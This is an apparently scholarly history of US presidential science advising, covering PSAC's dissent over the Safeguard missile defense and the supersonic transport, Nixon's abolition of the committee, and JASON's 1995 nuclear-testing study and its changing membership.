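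By 1970 PSAC's advice on missiles was reaching Henry Kissinger through his own analysts. That January one of them, Lynn (1970), summarized a letter from Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*. Lynn told Kissinger that the panel thought the administration's new missile defense inferior to alternatives that the Army was already studying. Killian, by contrast, had taken his missile panel's findings directly to Eisenhower.

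### Decoys and radars

The dispute over missile defense was nearly as old as PSAC. A defense against ballistic missiles has to find an incoming warhead, distinguish it from everything else in the sky and destroy it within minutes. The American system had two interceptors, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would intercept incoming warheads above the atmosphere, and the much faster Sprint would intercept the rest in their last seconds of flight.

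An attacker could release light balloons as decoys beside a heavy warhead. With no air in space to slow them, the balloons follow the same path as the warhead, and a radar may be unable to tell them apart. The defender must either shoot at everything and run out of interceptors, or wait until the atmosphere slows the balloons. By then only Sprint can intercept the warhead, and it protects only a small area around its launchers.

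The radars were the other weak point. They were large, expensive and few, and the interceptors could not find their targets without them. An attacker could strike the radars first, or explode a warhead high above them and disturb the air enough to block their signals for several minutes. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained these problems to the public in Scientific American in March 1968.

The arguments had helped persuade Eisenhower and Kennedy not to deploy a missile defense. In 1967 McNamara, who agreed with them, brought every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defense research to see Johnson. All except John Foster, then the Pentagon's research director, opposed deployment. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a history sympathetic to scientists who spoke out, records that Johnson was not impressed. He had an election coming, and on September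 14 Richard Nixon warned that the lack of a missile defense would hurt Johnson as the "missile gap" had once hurt the Republicans.

Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system called Sentinel, meant to stop a small Chinese attack. In the same speech he named the scientists who had met Johnson and cited their opposition to a heavier system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light system.

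### The 1969 hearings

The Army planned to put some of Sentinel's nuclear interceptors near large cities. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a later chapter of the same book, scientists informed and helped organize the suburban residents who objected. On March 14, 1969, President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, made defense of the Minuteman missile silos the main purpose and renamed the system Safeguard.

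The new purpose made the radars a greater problem. A concrete silo can survive a nearby explosion that would wreck a radar, so an attacker who wanted to destroy the silos could destroy the radars protecting them first. Safeguard used components designed for Sentinel's very different task.

A Senate subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee heard the objections in public that spring. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against Johnson's plan in March, and Hornig testified against deployment in May. Three former science advisers testified that year, not two as Simmons remembered. Almost all the sitting PSAC members thought Safeguard senseless, and the administration asked them to keep that view confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist on PSAC who would endorse a limited deployment if the government also developed a better system.

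Senators kept asking which independent scientists supported the plan. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird sent a list of eight. Gore invited four of them, and one declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified." Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner testified in favor, but they hoped Safeguard would grow into a defense of the whole population, which Nixon had specifically rejected.

Deputy Secretary David Packard, who had run the administration's review, then named Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside scientist he had consulted. Two days later, Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky thought the deployment unwise. It later emerged that Foster had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced his decision.

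In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment, and the government went ahead with the first two sites.

### The O'Neill panel

The next year the administration asked for more sites. Foster told the subcommittee that he had gathered a group of scientists, most of them opposed to Safeguard, and asked them to put politics aside. He said they had reported that the equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted, but he would not release their findings. Two members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, had each chaired PSAC's strategic panel. Both wrote to Gore to deny that the group had supported Foster's case. When Gore invited them to testify, Goldberger called the deployment "spherically senseless," meaning it made no sense from any direction.

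The Pentagon released the findings that July. The group, led by the engineer Lawrence O'Neill, believed the government could devise a more cost-effective defense of the silos, and it reached no consensus on defense against China. Foster may have had a narrower passage in mind, but the conclusions were not an endorsement.

The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, after a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had limited missile defenses. The site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. The system was never attacked, so its closure does not prove that the scientists were right about decoys. Supporters had also valued Safeguard as something to trade in the treaty talks, and the physicists had no special authority on that question.

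### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to pay for most of the development of a supersonic transport, or SST, largely because Britain and France were building the Concorde. The Stanford Research Institute had already found no economic justification for the project. Boeing won the contract in 1967 with a wing that swung back in flight, and a year later admitted that the wing's machinery was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which managed the program, accepted a bigger aircraft. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, gives the figures for both designs.

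| | Kennedy's 1963 target | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, pounds | 350,000 | 750,000 |
| Sonic boom while cruising, pounds per square foot | below 1.5 | 2 |
| Sonic boom while accelerating, pounds per square foot | below 2 | 3.5 |

A sonic boom is the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound. It reaches the ground along the whole supersonic path, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, with an average overpressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained.

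Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office. An interagency committee reported serious doubts about the aircraft's economics and said that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable. DuBridge also convened a panel of outside experts under Garwin, who was then a PSAC member. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. On September 23, 1969, Nixon announced that the program would continue, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

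In March 1969 DuBridge had written that the government should not subsidize an aircraft that was neither commercially attractive nor accepted by the public. In April 1970 he told Senator William Proxmire, the program's main opponent in the Senate, that he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems. That month he also wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin Report was "highly critical" of the program. To another congressman he said, "I am a soldier." A president is entitled to an aide who accepts his decisions, but DuBridge's letter to Reuss misrepresented the panel's report.

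### Garwin testifies

DuBridge had mentioned the Garwin Report in public, so several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He appeared only by invitation and did not discuss the report. He described how the FAA had relaxed the contract's specifications each time Boeing missed them, until it was doubtful whether the aircraft could use existing airfields.

His most quoted remark was that the SST would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets leaving together. He was comparing the SST's 125 decibels with the limit of 108 for ordinary jets. Sound energy rises tenfold with every 10 decibels, so the comparison was correct in terms of energy: a difference of 17 decibels means 10^1.7, or about 50, times as much. But perceived noise only doubles with every 10 decibels, so people near the runway would have found the SST about three times as noisy as one jumbo jet.

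Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited congressmen who supported the program. Another insider, Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 alongside MacDonald, who had by then joined the council. Train warned that 500 supersonic aircraft might raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 percent over several years and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Later work suggested that the water mattered less than he thought and that the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust possibly mattered more.

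The House voted 176 to 172 in May 1970 to continue the program. In December the Senate voted against it, 52 to 41. Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge that fall, issued a protest signed by 34 scientists and engineers, but Congress ended the program in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

Garwin probably did not decide the outcome. *The Supersonic Transport* gives more credit to William Shurcliff, a Bostonian who ran a league against the sonic boom in his spare time, using only public information. Congress was also short of money and increasingly worried about the environment. But the White House could act against PSAC much more easily than it could punish Shurcliff.

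### Soucie v. David

Reuss had asked for the Garwin Report for months before the White House refused. Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and a colleague from the Sierra Club then sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress had passed in 1966. The trial judge dismissed the case because he regarded OST as part of the president's staff and the Garwin Report as a presidential document.

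On April 13, 1971, a few weeks after Congress ended the program, the appeals court reversed him. Chief Judge David Bazelon reasoned in the D.C. Circuit's *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (1971) that an office that only advised the president might count as his staff. But OST had also taken over the job of evaluating federal research programs from the National Science Foundation (NSF). When Congress let Kennedy create OST in 1962, a House committee had expected its director to answer questions that the science adviser had been free to refuse. The court therefore concluded that OST was an agency and that the Garwin Report was one of its records.

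Instead of ordering the release of the Garwin report, the judges sent the case back so that the trial judge could read it and decide which parts to withhold. The law protects advice and recommendations inside the government, but normally not facts, unless they cannot be separated from the advice. The government released the report that August, which left nothing to decide, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971). Kennedy had set up OST to strengthen his science adviser, but this made the adviser's papers easier to obtain.

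### Private advice and public dissent

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to defend private advice. He argued that officials will not speak frankly if they expect to read their words in the newspaper. Judges confer privately with their clerks, and members of Congress with their assistants. The president answers to the voters for his decision, whether the advice behind it was good or bad. Another argument for private advice, which Wilkey did not make, is that a president who expects his advisers to campaign against him will appoint people who agree with him.

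The case for openness is that Congress can learn little without it. On missile defense, the people with the necessary clearances mostly worked for the executive branch, and officials chose which of them to quote. Primack and von Hippel add that the 1969 debate covered the system's capabilities without revealing its secret details, so security did not require silence about the general argument. Bazelon thought the public's need for information was especially great in science, where knowledge was growing faster than people's ability to control its effects.

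Wilkey suggested a compromise in which a panel member could tell Congress everything he thought about the SST, provided he did not reveal exactly what he had told the president. Garwin had in effect already done this. The compromise protects a president's deliberations legally, but much less so politically, since anyone who heard Garwin testify could guess what his panel had recommended.

Goldberger and Drell had the strongest case for speaking out, because Foster had already used their committee's authority in public. Once an official quotes confidential advice to win an argument, the main reason for keeping it confidential is gone. Richard Blankenbecler's proposal that IDA be free to correct officials in public was based on the same principle.

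### Nixon abolishes the committee

In the fall of 1972, after his reelection, Nixon decided to dismantle the White House science offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), PSAC's members had submitted the customary resignations, and Nixon accepted them and appointed nobody new. OST was harder to remove because it had been created by a reorganization plan that Congress had allowed to take effect. On January 26, 1973, Nixon sent Congress a new reorganization plan to abolish it. PSAC formally ceased to function on July 1, when OST closed, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 209 President's Science Advisory Committee*.

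Guyford Stever, the director of NSF, became science adviser as well. Killian complained in 1974 that Stever had no part in defense matters and reported to the secretary of the treasury.

In his message to Congress, reprinted in the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), Nixon presented the change as a matter of efficiency. He wanted a smaller Executive Office, and he said that agencies such as NSF had become strong enough to do the work themselves. On military technology, he would rely primarily on the Defense Department.

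This was partly true. The same plan abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council, chaired by Agnew, and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had campaigned against the president. But closing OST and the space council together saved only a little over $2 million a year. The claim that the Pentagon could replace PSAC was even weaker, because defense officials had misdescribed outside scientists' views of Safeguard for two years.

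White House staff later described the scientists as disloyal. A paper from the Ford years, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, calls OST a "special pleader" for scientists and often a critic of the president. Simmons considered PSAC's role in the SST fight the most damaging episode. There had been trouble earlier, in 1969, when DuBridge recommended the chemist Franklin Long to head NSF and Nixon's political staff objected. The White House withdrew the offer and then renewed it, but Long turned it down.

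Simmons also blamed Vietnam, because both Johnson and Nixon came to treat the science advisers as representatives of a profession that opposed them. But Johnson's relations with scientists were at least as bad as Nixon's, and he kept the committee for five years. The war better explains why PSAC had few supporters in the White House than why it ended when it did.

PSAC had also become less useful to a president. In 1971 the White House asked the science staff for new technology projects that would show the public quick results, but mostly got requests for more money for existing ones. The evidence suggests that the reorganization gave Nixon the occasion to abolish PSAC, and that the dissent and the weak results left nobody close to him with a reason to save it.

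### The return of a science office

Scientists began lobbying for a replacement almost at once. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Killian proposed a three-member council in the White House, and in June 1974 Vice President Gerald Ford told Killian and the academy's president that he would support a bill. Ford became president in August, and that month a White House aide, Whitehead (1974), warned a colleague that relations with scientists had been strained since PSAC's abolition and advised inviting people from beyond the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment."

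In May 1976 Ford signed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy, with a director whom the Senate must confirm. Because a statute created the office, a president cannot end it simply by accepting resignations. Congress can require the director to testify, but a president may give the same person a second title, assistant to the president, and in that role the adviser can keep advice confidential by declining to testify. When someone holds both titles, it is not always clear which rule applies. A committee of outside scientists took longer to return, and the present council dates from 1990.

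### FACA and JASON

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, or FACA, in October 1972, during PSAC's last months. Thousands of outsiders were advising the government by then, and few people knew who they were. The act requires each advisory committee to have a written charter, which expires after two years unless the government renews it, and a fair balance of viewpoints among its members. Committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes, although officials may close sessions on classified information.

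The act exempts committees advising the CIA or the Federal Reserve, and committees made up entirely of federal employees. Federal regulations also exempt committees whose work is mainly operational, and the agency concerned decides whether a committee qualifies (Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 102-3*). Exempt groups may still become known. *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified* (Aftergood 2013) reported that the director of national intelligence had named seven outside committees to Congress.

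JASON chooses its own members and meets in secret, so it does not follow these rules. The most likely legal reason is that it works through a contractor, which in recent years has been MITRE. The act covers committees that an agency sets up or "utilizes," and in 1989 the Supreme Court read that word narrowly. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover a panel assembled by a private contractor for the Food and Drug Administration. A critic could answer that JASON began at the Pentagon's encouragement and works almost entirely for federal agencies, so the contractor is only a formality. That argument has some force, but the 1990 decision makes it hard to win.

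The arrangement affects even unclassified reports. The Federation of American Scientists reported that DARPA had refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON study called "Counterspace," partly on the grounds that it was deliberative material. According to FAS, the Agriculture Department gave a similar reason for withholding a study of new ways to evaluate crop production. OST had claimed the same protection for internal advice in the case of the Garwin Report, and Bazelon's court had ruled that it does not normally cover facts.

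## JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing

On August 3, 1995, fourteen scientists finished the summary of a JASON study on whether the United States still needed to test nuclear weapons. The government cleared it for release within a day, though agencies have withheld some JASON reports for years. On August 11, President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Finkbeiner treats JASON's work on test bans as the exception to the general uncertainty about the group's influence, and this study is the best-known example.

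### From question to report

A JASON study still starts with negotiation over the question, partly at the group's spring and fall meetings. Sidney Drell, who led the 1995 study, called the process "wonderfully informal" in Palevsky's *Interview with Sidney Drell* (2007). The members want a question they can answer, and say they will not spend a summer "standing around admiring the problem." When Gerald Joyce took over JASON in 2011, he planned to list keywords for each member's expertise and ask the regular sponsors which ones they needed most.

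In La Jolla, the sponsor's staff and other experts brief the members, who do calculations and write drafts for their colleagues to criticize. This is often the only independent review the work gets, because journals cannot send secret papers to outside reviewers and the few government scientists who know a classified subject may have stopped questioning one another. The review suffers when members come for only part of the summer, which Finkbeiner found was a growing problem.

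The report normally goes to the sponsor in the fall, but the dates on published reports vary much more, to judge by the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. A 1994 study of nuclear weapons is dated November 1994, but a 1995 review of radars for ships and aircraft is dated January 1998. JASON can also meet for a week or two in winter to study urgent subjects.

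The November 1994 report prepared the way for the testing study. The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, had asked JASON to assess "science-based stockpile stewardship," its plan to keep warheads working through computing, laboratory experiments and inspection instead of test explosions. Mello (1995) reviewed the report in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, written for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the Livermore laboratory. He complained that the department had not asked which projects were essential or whether they were worth their cost, so the report was of little use in judging the plan. He also argued that JASON was not independent, because Drell and many other members had close ties to the department.

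The first complaint is stronger, because a sponsor that helps write the question can leave out issues it doesn't want examined. The second applies to nearly anyone who could have done the work, since scientists can learn how warheads perform only with the department's permission. Outsiders did try to reach the group. *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Cochran and Paine, 1994) was a memorandum to the summer study's participants on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organization.

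### How small is a nuclear test?

The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and by 1995 diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the complete ban that Eisenhower and Kennedy had failed to secure. They disagreed about the largest explosion the treaty should allow. For a year and a half, the United States had sought to exempt only "hydronuclear" tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT. France wanted a higher limit, Russia wanted tens of tons, and the Pentagon wanted the right to test at 500 tons if a serious fault appeared in a weapon.

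The size of a test matters because a modern warhead explodes in steps. The first stage, called the primary, uses ordinary explosive to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. In a process called boosting, heat from the reaction ignites a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and their fusion releases neutrons that greatly speed up the chain reaction. The boosted primary then sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the energy. A very small test stops before boosting and shows only the first steps.

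Drell's group included long-standing JASON members such as Richard Garwin, Freeman Dyson and Fredrik Zachariasen. It also included four veterans of the weapons laboratories: John Richter and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos, Seymour Sack of Livermore and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia. Drell had led a review of the arsenal's safety for Congress in 1990, with Charles Townes and John Foster.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) assumed in *Nuclear Testing* that the United States would keep a credible deterrent, continue to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and design no new ones. They reviewed each type of warhead due to stay in service, drawing on the results of more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. For each type they looked at the performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield the primary is expected to give and the lowest yield it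 needs to give. They judged every margin adequate and thought that simple measures could widen them all, such as replacing the boost gas more often. The tritium in it decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so fresher gas gives a more reliable boost.

They then considered what each size of test could add.

| Size of test | What it could show | What Drell and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction ("subcritical") | How explosive and nuclear material behave together | Useful; a treaty should allow it |
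| Under 4 pounds | At best, whether an accidental detonation at one point gives a nuclear yield | The primary must first be drastically altered; no need for it |
| Up to 100 tons | Fission before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Ignition and early burning of the boost gas | Some added confidence, if tests continue indefinitely |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Full primary yield and ignition of the secondary | Possibly needed to certify the repair of a very serious fault |

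The 500-ton test had the most support, and the group took it seriously. Theory and some past results suggested that scientists could extrapolate from the early burning of the gas to the yield of an identical primary with full boosting. This works only if the primaries are identical, so if a factory later remade the part by a different process, only a test of the remade weapon would bear directly on its reliability. A few years of tests would improve the computer models but wouldn't solve this problem. The tests would therefore have to continue for as long as the weapons did, and the treaty would limit the size of tests instead of banning them.

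The group concluded that its findings were "consistent with" a permanent ban, provided the treaty had the usual clause letting a country withdraw to protect its supreme national interests. This wording stops short of recommending that the president sign. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption about new designs, since a government that wanted new warheads would have much more reason to test. The group conceded that small changes from aging and remanufacture might add up over the decades and reduce confidence.

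### The laboratories' position

The laboratory directors, who would have to vouch for the weapons, were less comfortable. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, described their views in a 2001 interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*. In the spring of 1995, the three directors met Energy Department officials and military commanders in Omaha to discuss what tests of each size could achieve. Hecker recalled that the laboratories thought they could do most of what was needed with tests of 1,000 tons, and that smaller tests would be less useful. Los Alamos considered hydronuclear tests important for safety, but Livermore considered them less valuable. Most people in the room favored a limit of a few hundred tons, but Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary did not.

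Later, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say yes, but that he also could not promise the weapons would stay reliable without tests. Hecker believed the general would have recommended testing if the directors had said yes.

Hecker thought the exchange led to an important change. Until then a laboratory director had certified a weapon once, when it entered the stockpile. Under the new policy the directors would report on it every year, which would make it easier for one of them to admit that he had lost confidence. Hecker agreed to support a ban on those terms, saying "I accept it, but I do not promote it," and asked officials not to present him as an advocate.

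Hecker and Drell's group disagreed less than the public argument suggested. Both thought that more could be learned from larger tests and that a strong stewardship program mattered most. Hecker said he would choose such a program over an occasional test. They differed over whether tests of a few hundred tons were worth conducting. Hecker, unlike the JASON scientists, would also have had to certify the weapons.

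### What Clinton relied on

Clinton's announcement on August 11 did not mention JASON. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could replace testing, and he repeated this later in the year (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

Robert Bell of the National Security Council explained the administration's reasoning in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that nobody would need tests once the stewardship program was complete, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried that before then a vital weapon might develop a fault so basic that engineers had to rebuild the design, and it wanted the treaty to allow 500-ton tests in that case. Officials thought they had very little chance of negotiating this, so Clinton promised instead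 to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the need arose.

JASON had recommended the same solution a week earlier, which is the best evidence in the documents for its influence. But such a clause is standard in American treaties, and officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Defense Secretary William Perry knew Drell from Stanford, where both had helped to run the same arms control center, so JASON had an easy way to get its findings to the Pentagon, but that doesn't prove the findings changed the Pentagon's position. Hecker, describing the meeting with Shalikashvili, mentioned Drell only as a model of how to give an honest answer. He also remembered hearing of the decision in the first week of August, about when JASON finished its summary, although Bell said that Clinton had decided on the night of the 10th.

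Other events pushed Clinton toward a complete ban. In May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely and agreed to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. On August 10 France indicated that it too would accept a complete ban.

It is safer to say that the 1995 study helped the administration sign the treaty than to say, as Finkbeiner does, that it allowed the signing. Clinton might well have gone ahead without JASON, though he could hardly have done so if the laboratory directors had been opposed. The study probably mattered more for weakening the technical case for 500-ton tests and giving Clinton something to show the public. Three days after his announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing* cited the study as powerful support for his decision.

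### Both sides quote the study

The Senate was already arguing about money for hydronuclear experiments. According to the Congressional Record, James Exon of Nebraska tried to remove the program from the defense bill, but the Senate kept it. Supporters cited JASON, and Drell complained that they had misrepresented his group.

On September 5 a senator who wanted more testing replied in the Congressional Record (1995). He cited the group's endorsement of experiments "that do not reach criticality" in support of the program, then called the study a "political report" whose conclusions were "generally preordained." He said that some of its authors favored hydronuclear tests and that the group had kept its wording vague so that its members could agree.

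He was wrong about the wording. The group endorsed experiments without a sustained chain reaction and, in the same conclusion, said that nobody had made a persuasive case for using hydronuclear tests to detect small changes in the weapons. His claim about hidden disagreement is harder to dismiss, because the summary records no dissents, whereas PSAC's 1961 review of test detection identified the section that one general did not accept. He also had some grounds for calling the conclusions preordained, since several members had worked for arms control for decades and the assumption about new designs favored a ban. But if the conclusions had been decided in advance, the group would probably not have granted that 500-ton tests could add confidence in the weapons.

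Opponents of a ban also cited JASON. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* noted that even JASON thought verifying a ban on very small tests would require on-site inspectors. JASON had made that remark about an agreement that allowed very small tests, and said it had not studied the question in detail.

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996. On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48; ratification required 67 votes in favor. According to Corden, senators doubted that the weapons would remain reliable, that anyone could detect cheating, and that the treaty would do much for American security. Hecker blamed the administration for preparing badly. By his account, Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, told the Senate that the treaty was a bad idea, and the other two laboratory directors, though more careful, failed to distance themselves from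 him. Opponents could then say that all three laboratories were against it.

JASON could do little about this, because senators who wanted to know whether the weapons would work turned to the men who certified them. Shalikashvili reviewed the treaty for Clinton afterward and supported it, but warned that it lacked the votes. The argument has since returned. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2025) describes the debate over resuming tests as "white hot," with much confusion about what hydronuclear and subcritical tests are.

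### Why other studies are harder to trace

The public can read the 1995 summary because its sponsor wanted it published. O'Leary opposed the limit that JASON had argued against, so she had good reason to release the findings quickly. Sponsors own JASON's reports and may never release a study that embarrasses them. In 2018 JASON wrote an unclassified report on satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, and the government classified it after someone asked for a copy, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

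Half or more of JASON's reports are classified from the start. JASON does not formally track what happens to any of them, and sponsors will usually discuss its influence only in general terms. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like "throwing raw meat to a lion." The members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars by criticizing such technologies. They may be right, but the savings are hard to show because nobody can say how long a canceled project would have lasted without JASON.

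The Army's rail gun is a named example of such a cancellation. A rail gun uses electric current to drive a projectile along two metal rails, faster than explosives can. JASON found that fitting one on a tank would require too many improbable advances, and the Pentagon's research chief ended the program on its advice. The evidence for JASON's influence is fairly good because the official who received the advice had the power to act on it, but it rests on Finkbeiner's account. The Navy, whose ships had room for the power supply, kept developing its own rail gun until 2021.

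She also writes that a JASON study "helped to doom" the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the Bush administration wanted. The timing suggests that JASON played a smaller part. The House voted in July 2007 to give the program nothing, JASON submitted its review in September, and Congress cut off the money in December. JASON's doubts probably helped those who had already decided against the warhead. JASON's influence on the fate of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small missile interceptors in orbit, is even harder to judge. JASON reviewed the plan in 1989, but so did the Defense Science Board, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the Clinton administration ended the program in 1993.

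The laser guide star has the clearest origin of all. Moving air blurs a telescope's view, and a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second can correct this if there is a bright star near the target to measure the blur. Usually there isn't one, so at JASON's 1982 summer study the Princeton physicist William Happer proposed making one by shining a laser on a layer of sodium atoms about 55 miles up so that they glow. The Pentagon, which wanted sharper pictures of satellites, kept the idea secret until 1991, and Happer published it in 1994 with Dyson and two others. Large observatories now use such lasers routinely. There is no serious doubt that JASON had the idea, but astronomers might have developed it anyway, because Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, two French astronomers, had published much the same proposal in 1985.

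## How JASON found new members and sponsors, 1973 to 2026

When JASON moved from IDA to the Stanford Research Institute in 1973, its main sponsor was still the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA. The agency had started funding materials science and computing, where a group of mostly physicists had less to offer. Over the next half century JASON recruited scientists from fields its founders knew little about and worked for at least ten other departments and agencies, from the Navy to the Census Bureau. JASON kept the right to choose its own members throughout, and DARPA ended its support in 2002 over that right. In 2019 JASON lost its Pentagon contract for reasons the responsible office would not discuss.

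### Who decides who joins

Current members suggest colleagues, and JASON's management, which Finkbeiner calls "self-appointed," decides whom to invite. Invitations are not always permanent, as in the case of Charles Schwartz in 1962. The government has no vote, but in practice it can keep someone out by refusing a security clearance.

Sponsors cannot remove a member either, and some long-serving members become senior advisers instead of leaving.

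Few other advisory bodies work like this. The groups closest to JASON in size and speed are the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA, and Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Their sponsors created them, help choose their members, and usually replace those members after a few years. The National Academy of Sciences elects its own members, as JASON does, but it prefers unclassified studies, does no research of its own and can take years to finish a report.

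JASON's members think they could not be honest advisers under any other arrangement. A sponsor who dislikes an answer can usually get a different one by replacing the advisers, and advisers appointed by an agency may hesitate to offend it. One sponsor described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical agency director who wants to develop a technology that turns out not to work. His own advisory board is reluctant to end the project and recommends more research. The director suspects that the board is being polite, so he asks JASON.

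FAS made a similar argument in late 2020, when it contrasted JASON with the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon panel that the Trump administration had been filling with political allies. FAS conceded that independence does not guarantee that JASON's advice will be right or have any effect.

JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from its sponsors' preferences but not from those of its members. The senator who attacked the 1995 testing study as political had no way to get a skeptic appointed to the group. The weapons laboratory veterans who took part made the study less one-sided, but JASON itself chose to include them.

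### Oceanographers, then biologists

The twenty or so physicists who founded JASON soon worked with a few scientists from other fields, such as the chemist Robert Gomer. JASON began to add non-physicists more deliberately after DARPA's interests changed in the early 1970s, though only "after some acrimony," Finkbeiner writes.

She does not say what the quarrel was about, but one reason for it may have been the way JASON works. Members criticize one another's calculations face to face. Physicists can do this for almost any problem that starts from the same basic equations, but they are much less useful at criticizing work in a field they have never studied. Physicists who enjoyed JASON because it felt like graduate school may also have worried that it would stop feeling that way.

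New sponsors made the change necessary. In the 1970s JASON began to work for the CIA, NASA and the new Department of Energy on subjects such as early climate models and pollution from supersonic airliners. Concern about that pollution had helped to defeat the American supersonic transport. The Navy wanted to know about the waves that submarines make inside the ocean. Seawater lies in layers of different density, and a moving submarine makes waves at the boundaries between them, much as a ship leaves a wake on the surface. If an enemy could detect those waves, it could find a submarine however quietly it ran.

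Another Navy study contributed to a method called ocean acoustic tomography. Temperature affects the speed of sound, so the time a sound pulse takes to cross a stretch of sea depends on how warm the water is along the way. By timing pulses along many crossing paths, scientists can map the temperature of a large volume of water, much as a CT scanner builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles.

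By the end of the 1980s JASON included oceanographers, geoscientists, astronomers, mathematicians, computer scientists, materials scientists and engineers. Most of them used the same mathematics as the physicists, but the biologists who began to join in the 1990s often did not. JASON held training sessions to help the physicists and biologists understand each other, and the physicists learned to sequence DNA.

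The biologists let JASON take on questions that its founders could not have answered. Members studied how to counter someone who used genetic engineering to make a deadlier microbe, whether Navy sonar exercises were causing whales to strand on beaches, and what the armed forces might gain from analyzing the genes of all their personnel. By 2011 only half the members were physicists, and the new head, Gerald Joyce, was a biochemist.

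JASON seems to have handled this change better than PSAC, whose members Simmons thought had become strangers to one another. JASON's members spend weeks together each summer, while PSAC's met for two days a month, so JASON's had more time to get to know one another.

Sponsors occasionally asked JASON for social science, usually to understand insurgents and terrorists. Joyce planned to tell them that JASON could not do it usefully.

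JASON's members call matching their skills to sponsors' questions "impedance matching," after the practice in electronics of choosing cables that pass the most current between them. By 2011 the match was good. Five to ten agencies were ordering studies, and JASON had more requests than it could accept. The Energy Department, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the intelligence agencies together accounted for about 60 percent of the questions. The rest came from a changing list of agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to detect radioactive material on cargo ships. Later sponsors included the National Science Foundation, which asked how large groups of satellites would affect astronomy, and the Census Bureau, which asked how to let researchers use confidential business data without exposing it. Several agencies also asked about artificial intelligence.

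### Claire Max and the women who followed

JASON had no women for its first 23 years. Claire Max, an astrophysicist at the Livermore laboratory who later helped astronomers use laser guide stars, became the first in 1983. In 2011 JASON had only three or four women.

Recruitment changed over the following years, and nine of the 23 people who joined between 2010 and 2019 (39 percent) were women. Such a change affects the whole group slowly because members stay so long. At 23 recruits a decade, JASON would need about 26 years to replace a membership of 60.

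The founders invited people they had worked with, and very few women held senior posts in physics in 1960. This explains the shortage of women in JASON's early years better than in its later ones, since by the 1980s there were women in all the fields it recruited from. A group that recruits through friends can easily keep choosing the same kind of person, and no appointing official had a duty to make JASON look elsewhere. Recruiting biologists probably helped, because women have long been better represented in biology than in physics.

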